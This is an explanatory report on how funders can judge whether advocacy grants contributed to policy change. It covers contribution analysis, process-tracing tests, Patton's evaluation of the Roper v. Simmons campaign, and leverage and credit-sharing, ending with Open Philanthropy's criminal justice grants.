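In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included the largest climate programme in US history up to then. It subsidised clean energy and did not cap emissions. No Republican voted for it, and Democrats used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate.

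Skocpol was right to predict that the next serious opportunity would probably come after 2016, and to warn against relying on Republican votes. But Skocpol also expected a future campaign to seek a limit on carbon, perhaps with the revenue going to citizens, and doubted that investment in clean technology could replace such a limit. The law that passed was closer to the proposals of clean energy advocates who had stayed out of the 2009 negotiations.

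A grant meant to win a national cap still counts as a failure. For a funder who wanted lower emissions by any route, the new law is a partial success twelve years late, and that funder would need to work out whether the earlier grants contributed to it. They may have kept experts and organisations in the field who later worked on the law, or taught Democrats to avoid a policy that opponents could call a tax. They may also have provoked the opposition that delayed action for a decade, as Skocpol's account suggests. The law's passage does not show which effect was larger.

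The law has also proved fragile. In July 2025, a Republican-controlled Congress ended or shortened many of the law's subsidies. By contrast, when Congress passed a law in December 2022 requiring the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages, twelve Republican senators voted for it.

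## Showing that a grantee contributed to a change

Twelve Republican senators voted for the marriage law of 2022, but the vote count doesn't show a funder whether its grants won over any of them. Before looking for evidence, an evaluator has to settle what the funder is claiming. A grant is the sole cause of a law if nothing else helped produce the law, which almost never happens in politics. It is a necessary cause if the law would have failed without it, even though other things were needed too. It made a contribution if it was one of several causes. It accelerated the law if the law would have passed anyway, but later.

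A law can have several necessary causes. In March 2004 South Dakota stopped allowing the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, after the bill passed the state house by two votes. Conner and Williams, who described the national campaign in 2005, quote an organiser who said that students had "flipped two legislators" and so won the state. If that is right, the bill would have failed without the students, but also without anyone else who had won over two of the members voting yes. If each of them takes credit for the whole law, the credit adds up to more than one law. The next section discusses this problem for funders.

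A group can also contribute without being necessary. If a bill passes by ten votes and a group persuaded three members, the group helped build the majority, but the bill would have passed anyway.

### What two years are worth

Suppose a state passes a law that makes schools replace taps that leak lead into drinking water. The benefits are worth $10 million a year for 30 years, by which time the old taps would have worn out anyway. A group with a $1 million grant campaigned for the law.

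If the law would otherwise have passed two years later, the grant added two years of benefits, worth $20 million. If the law would never have passed without the grant, the grant added all 30 years, worth $300 million. The grant is worth 15 times as much in the second case, even though the law, the campaign and the evidence of the group's work could be identical in both.

Usually the funder doesn't know which case it is in. If there is an 80% chance that the law would have come two years later and a 20% chance that it would never have come, the grant is worth (0.8 × $20 million) + (0.2 × $300 million), or $76 million. Because $60 million of that comes from the unlikely case, the funder should look hardest for evidence on whether the law could have failed for good, such as whether similar bills had died in neighbouring states or the governor was about to leave office.

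Speeding up a policy change can still be worth a lot when the harm it prevents is severe and permanent. For example, a child who drinks leaded water during a two-year delay does not recover when the law passes.

### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne proposed contribution analysis as a way to judge what a programme had added when nobody could run an experiment. Mayne (2001), in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*, wrote mainly for public managers, but evaluators of advocacy have since adopted the method. Mayne later set it out in six steps, which for the school water law would look like this:

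1. Set out the question. Did the group help the law pass, and could a group of its size plausibly have done so?
2. Write down the theory of change, meaning the chain of events that was supposed to lead from the grant to the law, along with the other things that might explain the result. Here the group drafts a clause, a legislator puts it in a bill, parents press the committee, and the committee approves it. A newspaper scandal about lead might also explain the vote.
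3. Gather the evidence that already exists for each link, such as emails, committee records and votes.
4. Write an account of what the group contributed and look for its weakest points.
5. Collect more evidence on those points, for example by interviewing the committee chair.
6. Revise the account.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* presents the method's steps as a loop, because revising the account often exposes a new gap in the theory. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, lists four conditions for a credible claim: the theory is reasonable, the programme carried out its activities, evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has assessed other influences.

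The method's weakness is that it has no fixed standard for how good the evidence must be. An evaluator can find some evidence for every link and write an account that reads smoothly, even if each piece of evidence would probably have existed without the grantee's contribution. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that practice has become so varied that people are unsure what claims the method supports and how to judge its quality.

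### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is stricter about evidence. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from another. Before looking for evidence, the evaluator states the claim and its rivals, works out what traces each would leave, and judges how likely each trace would be if the claim were true and if it were false. CDI (2015), a practice paper on the method, illustrates these steps with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

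Collier describes four tests, which differ in what passing and failing them would mean. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test slightly favours the claim but is not enough to confirm or reject it. Failing a hoop test rules out the claim, though passing it proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms the claim, while failing it weakens it only a little. A doubly decisive test confirms the claim if passed and eliminates it if failed.

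The table shows these differences with made-up percentages for the school water law, using the updating rule from earlier in the report. The evaluator starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the group contributed to the bill.

| Test | Evidence | Found if the group contributed | Found if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor thanks the group in a speech | 60% | 40% | 50% | 31% |
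| Hoop | The group was in touch with the sponsor's office before the bill appeared | 95% | 50% | 56% | 6% |
| Smoking gun | Wording from the group's dated draft appears in the later bill | 30% | 3% | 87% | 32% |
| Doubly decisive | The full drafting file traces a clause to the group | 95% | 3% | 95% | 3% |

We can check the smoking gun with 1,000 hypothetical bills of this kind. The group contributed to 400 of them, and 120 of those contain its wording. Of the 600 it did not contribute to, 18 also contain matching wording. The group therefore contributed to 120 of the 138 bills with a match, or about 87%, and to 280 of the 862 bills without one, or about 32%.

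Not finding the wording lowers belief by only eight points, because legislators often put a group's idea into their own words. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: if you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you can be fairly sure there is none, because you would have felt the coins. A search for copied wording is usually less conclusive, so the evaluator has to ask how likely the wording would be to appear if the grantee had contributed.

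The 3% deserves the most scrutiny. If the group and the sponsor could both have copied an older law from another state, a match might occur in 10% of cases where the group contributed nothing, and finding one would raise belief in a contribution to only 67%. The starting figure also matters. With the 3% unchanged, a sceptic who began at 20% would end at 71% instead of 87%.

Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, because the same clue can belong to different tests depending on what the evaluator already knows. According to BetterEvaluation, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available, so an evaluator normally has to combine several weaker pieces and check that they don't all come from the same source.

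Evaluators can also bias their findings unintentionally by changing their explanation when the evidence doesn't support it. If the group turns out never to have contacted the sponsor's office, the evaluator may decide that it must have influenced the sponsor through a journalist. That could be true, but it is a new claim, and the evaluator should look for evidence that would be expected only if it were true, such as the journalist's questions to the sponsor. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) recommend setting explicit criteria for evidence, partly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes.

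Evidence for another cause doesn't always count against the grantee, because explanations may be compatible, as Collier (2019) added in *2019 Addendum*. A newspaper scandal might have forced the legislature to act while the group supplied the clause. In that case, proof that the scandal mattered shouldn't make us less confident that the group contributed.

An evaluator can be 87% confident that the group contributed, but the contribution may still be tiny. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. Befani and Mayne combine the two methods in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, and they also aim to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure it. To estimate whether the group gained two years or thirty, the evaluator needs comparisons, such as other states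 that had a lead scandal but no such group.

### Patton's evaluation of a Supreme Court campaign

Several foundations committed over $2 million to a nine-month campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, then commissioned an evaluation to find out whether the money had made a difference. Patton (2008), in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, described the evaluation's method and conclusion but did not name the case, because the advocates wanted the details kept secret.

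The description fits *Roper v. Simmons*. The Court took the case in January 2004, heard it nine months later, and ruled in March 2005 that states could not execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18. Atlantic was one of the campaign's funders. Conner and Williams put the money from three foundations at $1.55 million, less than Patton's total. The coalition lobbied state legislatures, promoted the message that "kids are different", and recruited organisations for 16 amicus briefs, which are written arguments from outsiders to a case.

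Patton used the philosopher Michael Scriven's General Elimination Method. The evaluator starts from the result, lists what might have caused it, and eliminates explanations that don't fit the evidence. The evaluation drew on interviews with 45 people, including the attorneys who argued each side before the Court. It also drew on hundreds of documents, including legal briefs, the Court's opinion, scholarly work on how justices decide, press coverage and the campaign's confidential files.

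Patton considered two main rival explanations. One was that the justices had decided entirely on the law and their existing views. The other was that outside influences had mattered, but the final push had mattered less than the others. Patton judged that the balance of evidence supported neither explanation, and concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

A critic could accept all of this evidence and still doubt the conclusion, because the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) divided five to four. Four justices in the majority had already made clear that they wanted to end the practice, so the campaign had to win over Anthony Kennedy or Sandra Day O'Connor. O'Connor dissented, so the result depended on Kennedy.

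Kennedy may have changed his mind before the campaign began. In 1989 he cast the fifth vote to allow the execution of juvenile offenders, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty Experts Describe Justice Kennedy's Mixed Legacy on Capital Punishment*. But in 2002 he joined the majority in *Atkins v. Virginia*, which banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities and relied partly on how many states had already done so. The Missouri Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to juvenile offenders in 2003, before the final push. It noted that five states had raised the minimum age for execution to 18 since 1989, The New York Times reported. The court also relied on how rarely juvenile offenders were sentenced to death, as Fagan and West point out in *The Decline of the Juvenile Death Penalty*.

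Conner and Williams emphasise that the coalition's arguments reappeared in Kennedy's opinion. This is more a hoop test than a smoking gun. If the opinion had ignored those arguments, the case that the campaign influenced it would be weak. But their presence doesn't show that the campaign supplied them, because *Atkins* had already shown lawyers which arguments were likely to work. One of the campaign's staff said they knew from a footnote in *Atkins* that the Court "counts states". Stronger evidence would be a fact or phrase in the opinion that only the campaign had supplied.

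The effect of the final campaign is also hard to separate from that of earlier work. Wyoming and South Dakota passed their bans only two months after the Court took the case, and the coalition had been planning its work in the states since 2002. The MacArthur Foundation had spent over $23 million on juvenile justice reform since 2000, some of it on the research about adolescents that the coalition used. Patton also stresses the years of groundwork. A funder who credited the whole ruling to the $2 million would greatly overestimate what a short campaign can buy.

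The best case for the campaign may be that it brought the ruling forward. Kennedy stayed on the Court until 2018, and throughout that time at least four other justices would probably have voted with him. If he was already close to changing his vote, a later case would probably have ended the same way. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Strategic Litigation* (2018) makes a similarly modest claim, that its grants helped "hasten" the end of the juvenile death penalty. But the Juvenile Law Center's *Roper v. Simmons Ten Years Later* (2015) counts 72 prisoners whose lives the ruling saved, and some of them could have been executed if it had come later.

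Patton acknowledged that the justices discussed the case in private and that, until they or their clerks spoke openly, "we are left to speculate". Private papers may eventually provide better evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens's papers, now open to the public, include private memos between justices about *Bush v. Gore*, according to PBS's *Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens' private papers made open*. A similar memo from Kennedy about the juvenile death penalty could confirm or overturn Patton's conclusion.

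Readers also have to take much of the evaluation on trust. A funder of the campaign paid for it, participants reviewed the drafts, and only a small group received the full report. Atlantic later hired Patton again. *Creating Momentum*, by Patton and Sherwood, concluded that about $60 million in grants between 2004 and 2016 had been "a contributing factor" in the growing momentum against the death penalty. None of this shows that either verdict is wrong, but it is a good reason for an outsider to read the evidence.

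### Why interviews mislead

Most evaluations of advocacy depend heavily on interviews. The Juvenile Law Center's *Roper v. Simmons Ten Years Later, Part 2* (2015) says that the history behind the ruling remains mostly in the memories and notes of the people who did the work. These people know the most, but they also have reasons to tell the story in a particular way.

Grantees need money, so they tend to claim credit whether or not they deserve it. Suppose that 95% of groups that contributed to a law would say so, and that 80% of groups that didn't would say so too. A funder who saw a 40% chance that a group contributed should raise that to only 44% after hearing the group's claim. Many people who claim too much credit are sincere, because a lobbyist remembers their own meetings with the sponsor but doesn't see the meetings other groups had.

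Officials, by contrast, have reason to understate a group's influence. A legislator wants voters to think the idea was hers, and a civil servant is supposed to weigh the evidence independently, so neither is keen to say that an advocacy group wrote the clause. Their denials are weak evidence that the group did nothing. Their praise can be equally weak evidence that it contributed, because saying something kind to a friendly group's funder takes little effort.

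Coalition members protect one another, since they will need each other in the next campaign and may share a funder. If five of them agree that a grantee was vital, they may be repeating a story they settled on together after the win. An evaluator should give their combined testimony little more weight than one member's account.

The most useful witnesses often have something to lose by what they say. An opposing lobbyist who, unprompted, blames a loss on the grantee is much better evidence than an ally's praise. Similarly, a grantee who credits a competitor provides strong evidence of the competitor's contribution. If opponents named the grantee unprompted in 25% of cases where it contributed and 5% of cases where it didn't, hearing one do so would raise the probability that the grantee contributed from 40% to 77%. Opponents can also exaggerate a grantee's power, especially when they are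 raising money to fight it.

The order of interview questions also matters. Starting with "How important was this group?" suggests that the group was important. It is better to ask first how the bill came about, who was involved and what nearly stopped it, and to mention the grantee only at the end. Asking for dates, emails and drafts helps too, because people tend to misremember who had an idea first once it has succeeded.

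### When claiming credit costs access

A grantee may have good reasons to keep its best evidence private. Officials take advice more readily when they can present the result as their own, and a group that boasts of writing a minister's policy may not be asked for help again. Publicity can also provoke opponents. In Patton's case, the advocates feared that a public report would expose their strategy and funding and endanger the ruling and later campaigns.

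Opponents do use information about a grantee's influence, and they could present a funder's proof of impact as evidence of improper influence. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used government records to report that White House staff with ties to a nonprofit had pushed for policies that the AI company Anthropic supported. A major investor in Anthropic had funded the nonprofit, and some people called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

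But secrecy also protects groups that achieve nothing. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel says that 70% of the work of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation he co-founded, consists of private memos and letters, each to a single policymaker. A commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit, and objected that invisible work has "no correction loop", because nobody criticises it or sees it fail. Charbel replied that he firmly credits CeSIA only with results the public can check now or soon, such as particular amendments to an international reporting framework. That is a sensible standard, but a published amendment still doesn't show who proposed it.

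An independent reviewer can check private evidence without publishing it. The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the memos, compares them with the final policy and speaks to officials, including some the grantee did not suggest. The reviewer then publishes a judgment, along with the number and type of sources and how much each piece of evidence changed that judgment. If the grantee lists 20 claims, the reviewer can choose five at random and investigate those thoroughly. If four of the 20 are false, the five have a 72% chance of including at least one false claim.

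Documents are more convincing if the grantee deposits them with a third party when it sends them, before anyone knows what the final policy will say. If even the third party shouldn't read them, the grantee can deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The hash shows that the draft existed by the date of the deposit, but not that an official received it, so the reviewer still needs the email or the official's confirmation. The grantee should deposit every draft it sends, so that it can't later show the reviewer only the one that matched the final policy.

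Secrecy can also have an end date. In Patton's case, the participants agreed to reconsider every year whether they could release the report. A funder could go further and set a default publication date, after which the grantee would have to justify keeping the evidence private.

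## Counting money drawn from other funders

US foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so outsiders can often find out who else paid for policy work, even though they may never see the private memo that changed a law. Funders often cite later gifts from other donors as an early success. Such gifts are a sign of merit if the donors judged the work worth funding, and they are also a benefit in themselves if the work would otherwise have had less money.

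Another funder's gift can be evidence that a campaign has merit, or money the first funder can take credit for, without being both. Suppose a foundation studies a campaign for a year and decides to support it without knowing about the first funder's grant. Its decision is good evidence that the campaign has merit, but the first funder can't take credit for the money. If a donor instead gives $1 million mainly as a favour to the first funder, the campaign has $1 million more because of that funder, but the gift is little evidence of the campaign's merit.

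### From a headline ratio to a net gain

Suppose a funder gives a campaign $10 million and other donors then give it $30 million. The funder could report a headline ratio of 3, or three outside dollars for each of its own. But if 40% of the later money would have come anyway, the grant drew in only $18 million, for a gross leverage of 1.8 outside dollars per dollar granted.

The donors would also have done something else with that $18 million. If its other use was 70% as valuable, moving it gave up $12.6 million worth of good elsewhere. The net leverage is the remaining $5.4 million, or 0.54 per dollar granted. In general:

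net gain = later money × (1 − share that would have come anyway) × (1 − relative value of its other use)

This gain comes on top of whatever the original $10 million achieves. The table gives the net gain per dollar granted under other assumptions, with a headline ratio of 3 throughout:

| Share that would have come anyway | Other use 30% as valuable | 70% as valuable | Equally valuable | 120% as valuable |
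|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.68 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 40% | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.12 |

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, points out that donors might otherwise have given the money to another organisation, saved it or spent it on themselves. If that other use was equally valuable, the funder achieved nothing by attracting the money, however much it attracted. If the other use was better, attracting the money did harm, and attracting more would have done more harm. A campaign is probably doing good if it attracts money that donors would have spent on yachts, but it may not be if the money would have gone to an excellent malaria charity.

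GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a similar example. A charity buys $5,000 worth of pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives by spending its money elsewhere. If we count everyone's spending, each life costs $10. If we count only the charity's spending and subtract the 250 lives, each costs about $6.67. GiveWell adopted the second method. A charity that ignored both the government's spending and the 250 lives could advertise a cost of $5 per life.

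When GiveWell applied this method to its recommended charities in 2017, the results ranged from 0.8 to 2 times the estimates that counted all costs equally. It warned that these adjustments relied on more guesswork than most of its analysis.

### Estimating what would have come anyway

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for a preventive malaria medicine programme if GiveWell did not. It also estimates that money from one of those funders would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. On these figures, a dollar from GiveWell keeps about 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto but only 44% in Togo.

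When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". But GiveWell had occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. A policy funder could also follow up its rejected applicants. If the groups it funds later raise an average of $3 million from others, and similar groups it narrowly rejected raise an average of $1.2 million, about 40% of the $3 million would probably have come anyway.

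Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) made this kind of comparison in *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, using British charities that had applied for lottery grants. They found no crowding out overall, meaning that grants did not cause others to give less, and grants helped small charities most.

An earlier American study, *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), was less encouraging. It examined more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities cut back their own fundraising. A funder may therefore be able to prevent much of this loss by asking grantees to keep looking for donors. Neither study was specifically about policy campaigns, so the figures are only a rough guide.

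When a grant leads other donors to withdraw money, the loss also depends on how much good that money does elsewhere. If a $10 million grant leads them to withdraw $4 million, the grantee has only $6 million more. But if the withdrawn money does 70% as much good elsewhere, the loss is worth $1.2 million, not $4 million.

### Matching funds

A funder that promises a dollar for every dollar others give can report at least one dollar from others for each dollar of its own, even if the promise changes nothing. Karlan and List (2007) tested such promises in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, with letters to about 50,000 previous donors to a US nonprofit. Mentioning a match raised donations per letter by 19%, so for every $119 that people gave, they would have given $100 without it. Offering three dollars for each dollar donated worked no better than offering one.

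*Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2011) found that offering to match donations can reduce what people give. Opera-goers in Munich gave more of their own money when a letter simply announced a large gift than when it offered to match their donations.

A match can increase giving only if donors believe the offer depends on their contributions, and many funders would pay the full amount regardless. The Haas, Jr. Fund's offer to the marriage campaign seems to have been a real match, because the fund gave much less when too few other donors contributed.

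### When two funders claim the same result

Suppose a campaign produces benefits worth $100 million, but only if two funders both pay for it. Each can truthfully claim that nothing would have happened without its grant. If both report the full benefit, they claim $200 million between them. Open Philanthropy tried to allow for this in its criminal justice grants by including a discount for "multiple attribution of credit" in its formula, which Sempere quotes in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*.

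The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is one way to divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total. It takes every order in which the participants could have joined, works out how much each adds on joining, and averages the results. Suppose funder A alone could pay for a smaller campaign worth $40 million, funder B alone could achieve nothing, and together they achieve $100 million:

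| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $40 million | $60 million |
| B, then A | $100 million | $0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $70 million | $30 million |

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit for a joint success, but it can mislead a funder deciding where to give next. If A has already committed its money, B would add $60 million in value by joining. B should therefore join if spending the same money elsewhere would produce $45 million. If B compared that $45 million with its Shapley value of $30 million, it would wrongly choose to spend elsewhere.

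Shapley values can also overstate what a grant would add. Suppose either funder could pay for the whole campaign alone, and a second grant would add nothing. Each has a Shapley value of $50 million, but once A has paid, B would achieve nothing by giving. Shapley values also require an estimate of what each funder would have achieved alone, which is as hard to know as any other counterfactual.

Funders may also disagree about who drew in whom. GiveWell (2011) warned that the higher the leverage a funder claims, the more likely someone else is leveraging that funder. A possible example is the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a US criminal justice group that the Public Welfare and Ford foundations created, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A work in progress*. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, lists $17 million for the group from Open Philanthropy since 2016 and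 $8.5 million from four other funders, including Ford and Public Welfare. Open Philanthropy could count the $8.5 million as money it drew in, but the two founding funders have at least as good a claim to have drawn in the $17 million.

### What Just Impact raised from others

In 2021 Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, led by the programme's head, Chloe Cockburn, because it had decided it could do more good elsewhere. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* said that the team had already attracted other major donors, and that Open Philanthropy hoped it would raise enough from others to have even more impact. Open Philanthropy now puts its starting grant at $52 million over three and a half years. Its staff told Sempere that leverage had been one of the main reasons for working on criminal justice,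 so Just Impact's later fundraising is a fair test of the programme.

Just Impact works partly through a nonprofit called the Accountable Justice Action Fund. ProPublica's *Accountable Justice Action Fund* shows that the nonprofit received $19.9 million in contributions in the year to August 2022, $11.5 million the next year and $2.1 million the year after.

Little of this seems to have been outside money. Grantable's *Accountable Justice Action Fund*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $44.15 million from Open Philanthropy's own action fund between 2020 and 2024, and $100,000 from the only other grantmaker it records. The compilation would miss gifts from individuals, but a single Open Philanthropy grant of $11.5 million in 2023 almost equals everything the nonprofit received in the year ending that August. The later fall in receipts to $2.1 million may therefore reflect the timing of Open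 Philanthropy's payments more than any loss of other donors.

Just Impact also advises donors who give directly to other groups. The Accountable Justice Action Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022) reports that other funders committed over $30 million on Just Impact's recommendation in 2022. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) gives a figure of over $5 million for 2023. Just Impact calculated both figures itself, and they count multi-year promises, not payments.

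The headline ratio depends on the denominator. Dividing the $35 million by Open Philanthropy's $52 million gives about 0.7. But the action fund spent most of its money on grants and only about $2.4 million on advising donors over roughly the same two years. Dividing by that gives about 15. If we again assume that 40% of the $35 million would have come anyway and that the rest would otherwise have gone to uses 70% as valuable, the net gain is $6.3 million, or about $0.12 per dollar of the starting grant and $2.60 per dollar spent on advice.

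The real numbers could be much higher or lower, because the tax returns don't list the donors or show what they would otherwise have done. In the year to August 2023, Just Impact also recommended $11.4 million in grants through a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend gifts. Donors to this fund can stay anonymous, according to InfluenceWatch, the Capital Research Center's website. So outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from new donors and how much from Open Philanthropy.

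Just Impact also had to find donors in a field that had recently gained a much richer organisation, the Just Trust. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic company, started the Just Trust in the same year as Just Impact. Inside Philanthropy's *CZI’s Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* compares the two. The Just Trust had $350 million to spend over five years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months*.

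### The rise and fall of criminal justice giving

*Funding for Criminal Justice Reform* (Wolfe, 2024) uses data from Candid, a nonprofit that tracks foundation grants. Commitments to criminal justice rose from $110.6 million in 2012 to $388 million in 2019 and $682.2 million in 2020. They fell by half in 2021, to $341.2 million. Incomplete data for 2022 showed $376.6 million.

These totals are unreliable. Researchers at the consultancy Bridgespan had analysed the same database three months earlier and found different totals for every year, with the peak in 2019. Bridgespan (2022) had put the total for 2019 at $343 million. The three largest funders of 2019 also gave Wolfe figures that differed from Candid's:

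| Funder and year | Candid's figure | Funder's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2019 | $116.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Ford, 2020 | $34.3 million | $117.1 million |
| Ford, 2021 | $29.3 million | $22.3 million |
| MacArthur, 2021 | $0 | $49 million |
| Arnold, 2019 | $23.9 million | $47.6 million |

According to Candid, Ford cut its giving by about 70% between 2019 and 2020, but Ford's own figures show a ninefold increase. Ford's 2019 figure excluded a $100 million commitment to improve the job prospects of people who had been in prison, and its 2020 total was part of a $1 billion programme for racial justice. Arnold said its giving fell by nearly $11 million in 2021 but rose by about $12 million the next year.

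Other reports also conflict. InfluenceWatch's *Criminal Justice Funders Forum* cites an Inside Philanthropy article saying that the forum's members, about 30 large funders, gave $500 million in 2023 and that most expected to give at least as much in 2024. The $500 million would be more than Candid recorded for the whole field in 2021 or 2022. But every criminal justice leader Wolfe consulted said funding had fallen, and both of Bridgespan's analyses showed a decline from the peak. Roll Call's *With Justice grants rescinded, nonprofit will shut down* (2025) describes a New York group whose private donors had begun to pull back from racial justice before the federal government cancelled the group's grants.

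Funding probably fell from its peak, but nobody can say reliably by how much, or even in which year it peaked. A funder that used these totals to judge its leverage could reach opposite conclusions depending on which year and database it chose.

### Merit, fashion or one circle of donors

The surge in donations in 2020 was mostly a response to a police officer's murder of George Floyd that May, rather than a judgment on earlier grants. The Minnesota Freedom Fund, a tiny bail charity until then, received over $30 million, according to Inside Philanthropy. The Movement for Black Lives raised $90 million that year, up from $2.7 million in 2019. If, say, 90% of strong groups and 80% of weak ones raised more money in 2020, an increase would be only weak evidence that a group was strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

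The later fall is also weak evidence that the work was bad, because some funders had always planned to leave. MacArthur had scheduled its programme to end in 2025, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Art for Justice spent $125 million over six years and then closed. In Inside Philanthropy's *Art for Justice Takes a Final Bow*, a leader of the fund predicted that most of its grantees would survive, but perhaps not all. Support from other donors that keeps a group going after its main funder leaves is a better test than gifts they make while that funder is still encouraging them.

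The early growth is harder to interpret. *A work in progress* describes a "cascade" of money after the American Civil Liberties Union began a campaign, funded by the Open Society Foundations, to halve the number of incarcerated adults. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why criminal justice why now* reports that Ford, MacArthur and Public Welfare had all made criminal justice a priority in the 1990s or 2000s, so the campaign didn't introduce them to the issue.

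Many of the funders also worked together. The Arnold foundation brought Ford, MacArthur and others into a coalition in 2015, according to *Momentum* (2018). From about 2017 many large funders belonged to the Criminal Justice Funders Forum, which *A New Normal* describes as a place where around 20 foundations coordinated their giving. The forum's early participants included four of the five funders that the Capital Research Center lists for the Alliance for Safety and Justice.

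Four funders who share research may choose better grants, but their gifts are not four independent judgments. The problem is worse when a few connected donors supply most of a field's money, as in AI safety. Arnold's coalition is somewhat stronger evidence because it included donors from both the left and the right, who were less likely to be following the same trend.

A later gift is the best evidence of a group's merit when the donor comes from outside the original funder's circle, does its own research, and chooses the group over others while the cause is unpopular. Since 2021, criminal justice reform has been unpopular enough to make such gifts informative. Just Impact could make its record much easier to judge by publishing, with the donors' permission, who gave on its advice, when they first considered the field, and where the money would otherwise have gone.

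## Criminal justice reform: early wins, reversals and a disputed verdict

Open Philanthropy spent about $200 million on US criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021, and published much of its reasoning during that time. Voters and legislators have since kept some of the movement's wins and undone others. People who have studied the grants still disagree about whether they were a good use of the money.

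### The case in 2014

Steven Teles, co-author of the 2011 critique of advocacy evaluation, argued in 2013 that criminal justice offered the best chance of finding good US grants quickly. Karnofsky (2014), in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, attributed this to low crime, tight government budgets, and some conservatives taking up a cause that progressives had long supported. Several advisers thought this might be a "unique moment" that would not last. Karnofsky acknowledged that other causes had higher stakes or fewer funders, but said they generally lacked such an opportunity.

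The best evidence came from the states. Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) noted that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007 with help from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large US charity. Pew forecast that these states would have about 11% fewer prisoners after five years than without the reforms. Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that a very successful national campaign might cut incarceration by 10% for ten years without increasing crime. With 2.2 million people in prisons and jails, that would avert 2.2 million years of incarceration. They counted only ten years because later governments might undo the changes.

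They left several questions open, including how incarceration affects crime, whether reform would happen without new money, and whether modest reforms would lead to larger ones or use up the attention larger ones needed.

The first grants were small by the programme's later standards. Mark Kleiman, a scholar who favoured swift and certain but short punishments, received $245,000 for research. Open Philanthropy (2014) announced the largest grant that July, $3 million over two years for Pew. The funder made the Pew grant partly to learn how philanthropists change policy, according to its *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017), but it renewed neither that grant nor Kleiman's.

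### A bet on one person

In 2015 the funder hired Chloe Cockburn from the American Civil Liberties Union to recommend at least $5 million a year in grants. GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015) describes the decision. Staff spoke to eight references and paid Cockburn for ten hours of trial work. She had other job offers, so nobody else went through the final stages. Staff did not expect to understand the full case for each grant and called the programme a bet on her judgment.

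They also listed their doubts in order of importance. Their greatest was that they had little evidence of Cockburn's political judgment, partly because her employer's effect on incarceration was hard to assess. They also thought they might come to see a stronger link between incarceration and public safety than she did. Her being less quantitative than most GiveWell staff was only a minor concern. A later reviewer can learn more from this list than from most grant reports, because the staff wrote it before they knew the results.

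Cockburn's plan, set out in Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy*, was based on her view that even an excellent set of state laws would cut a state's incarceration by only about 25% over ten years. Deeper cuts would require voters to become much less willing to imprison people, which she believed would take a large movement led by people affected by crime and prison. She therefore funded groups of former prisoners, crime survivors and community organisers, along with campaigns to change how prosecutors charge people. Most grants were for general support, so grantees could choose which reforms to pursue.

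The stated goal was to reduce incarceration safely, but the funder judged success by how much incarceration fell. A reform that freed people but frightened voters could therefore seem successful until those voters responded at the next election.

### What a grant had to achieve

Open Philanthropy tested grants with a rule of thumb where it could. It valued each year of prison averted at $50,000 and each year of jail at $100,000, and wanted benefits of at least 100 times the cost. After discounts for uncertainty and shared credit, a prison grant passed if:

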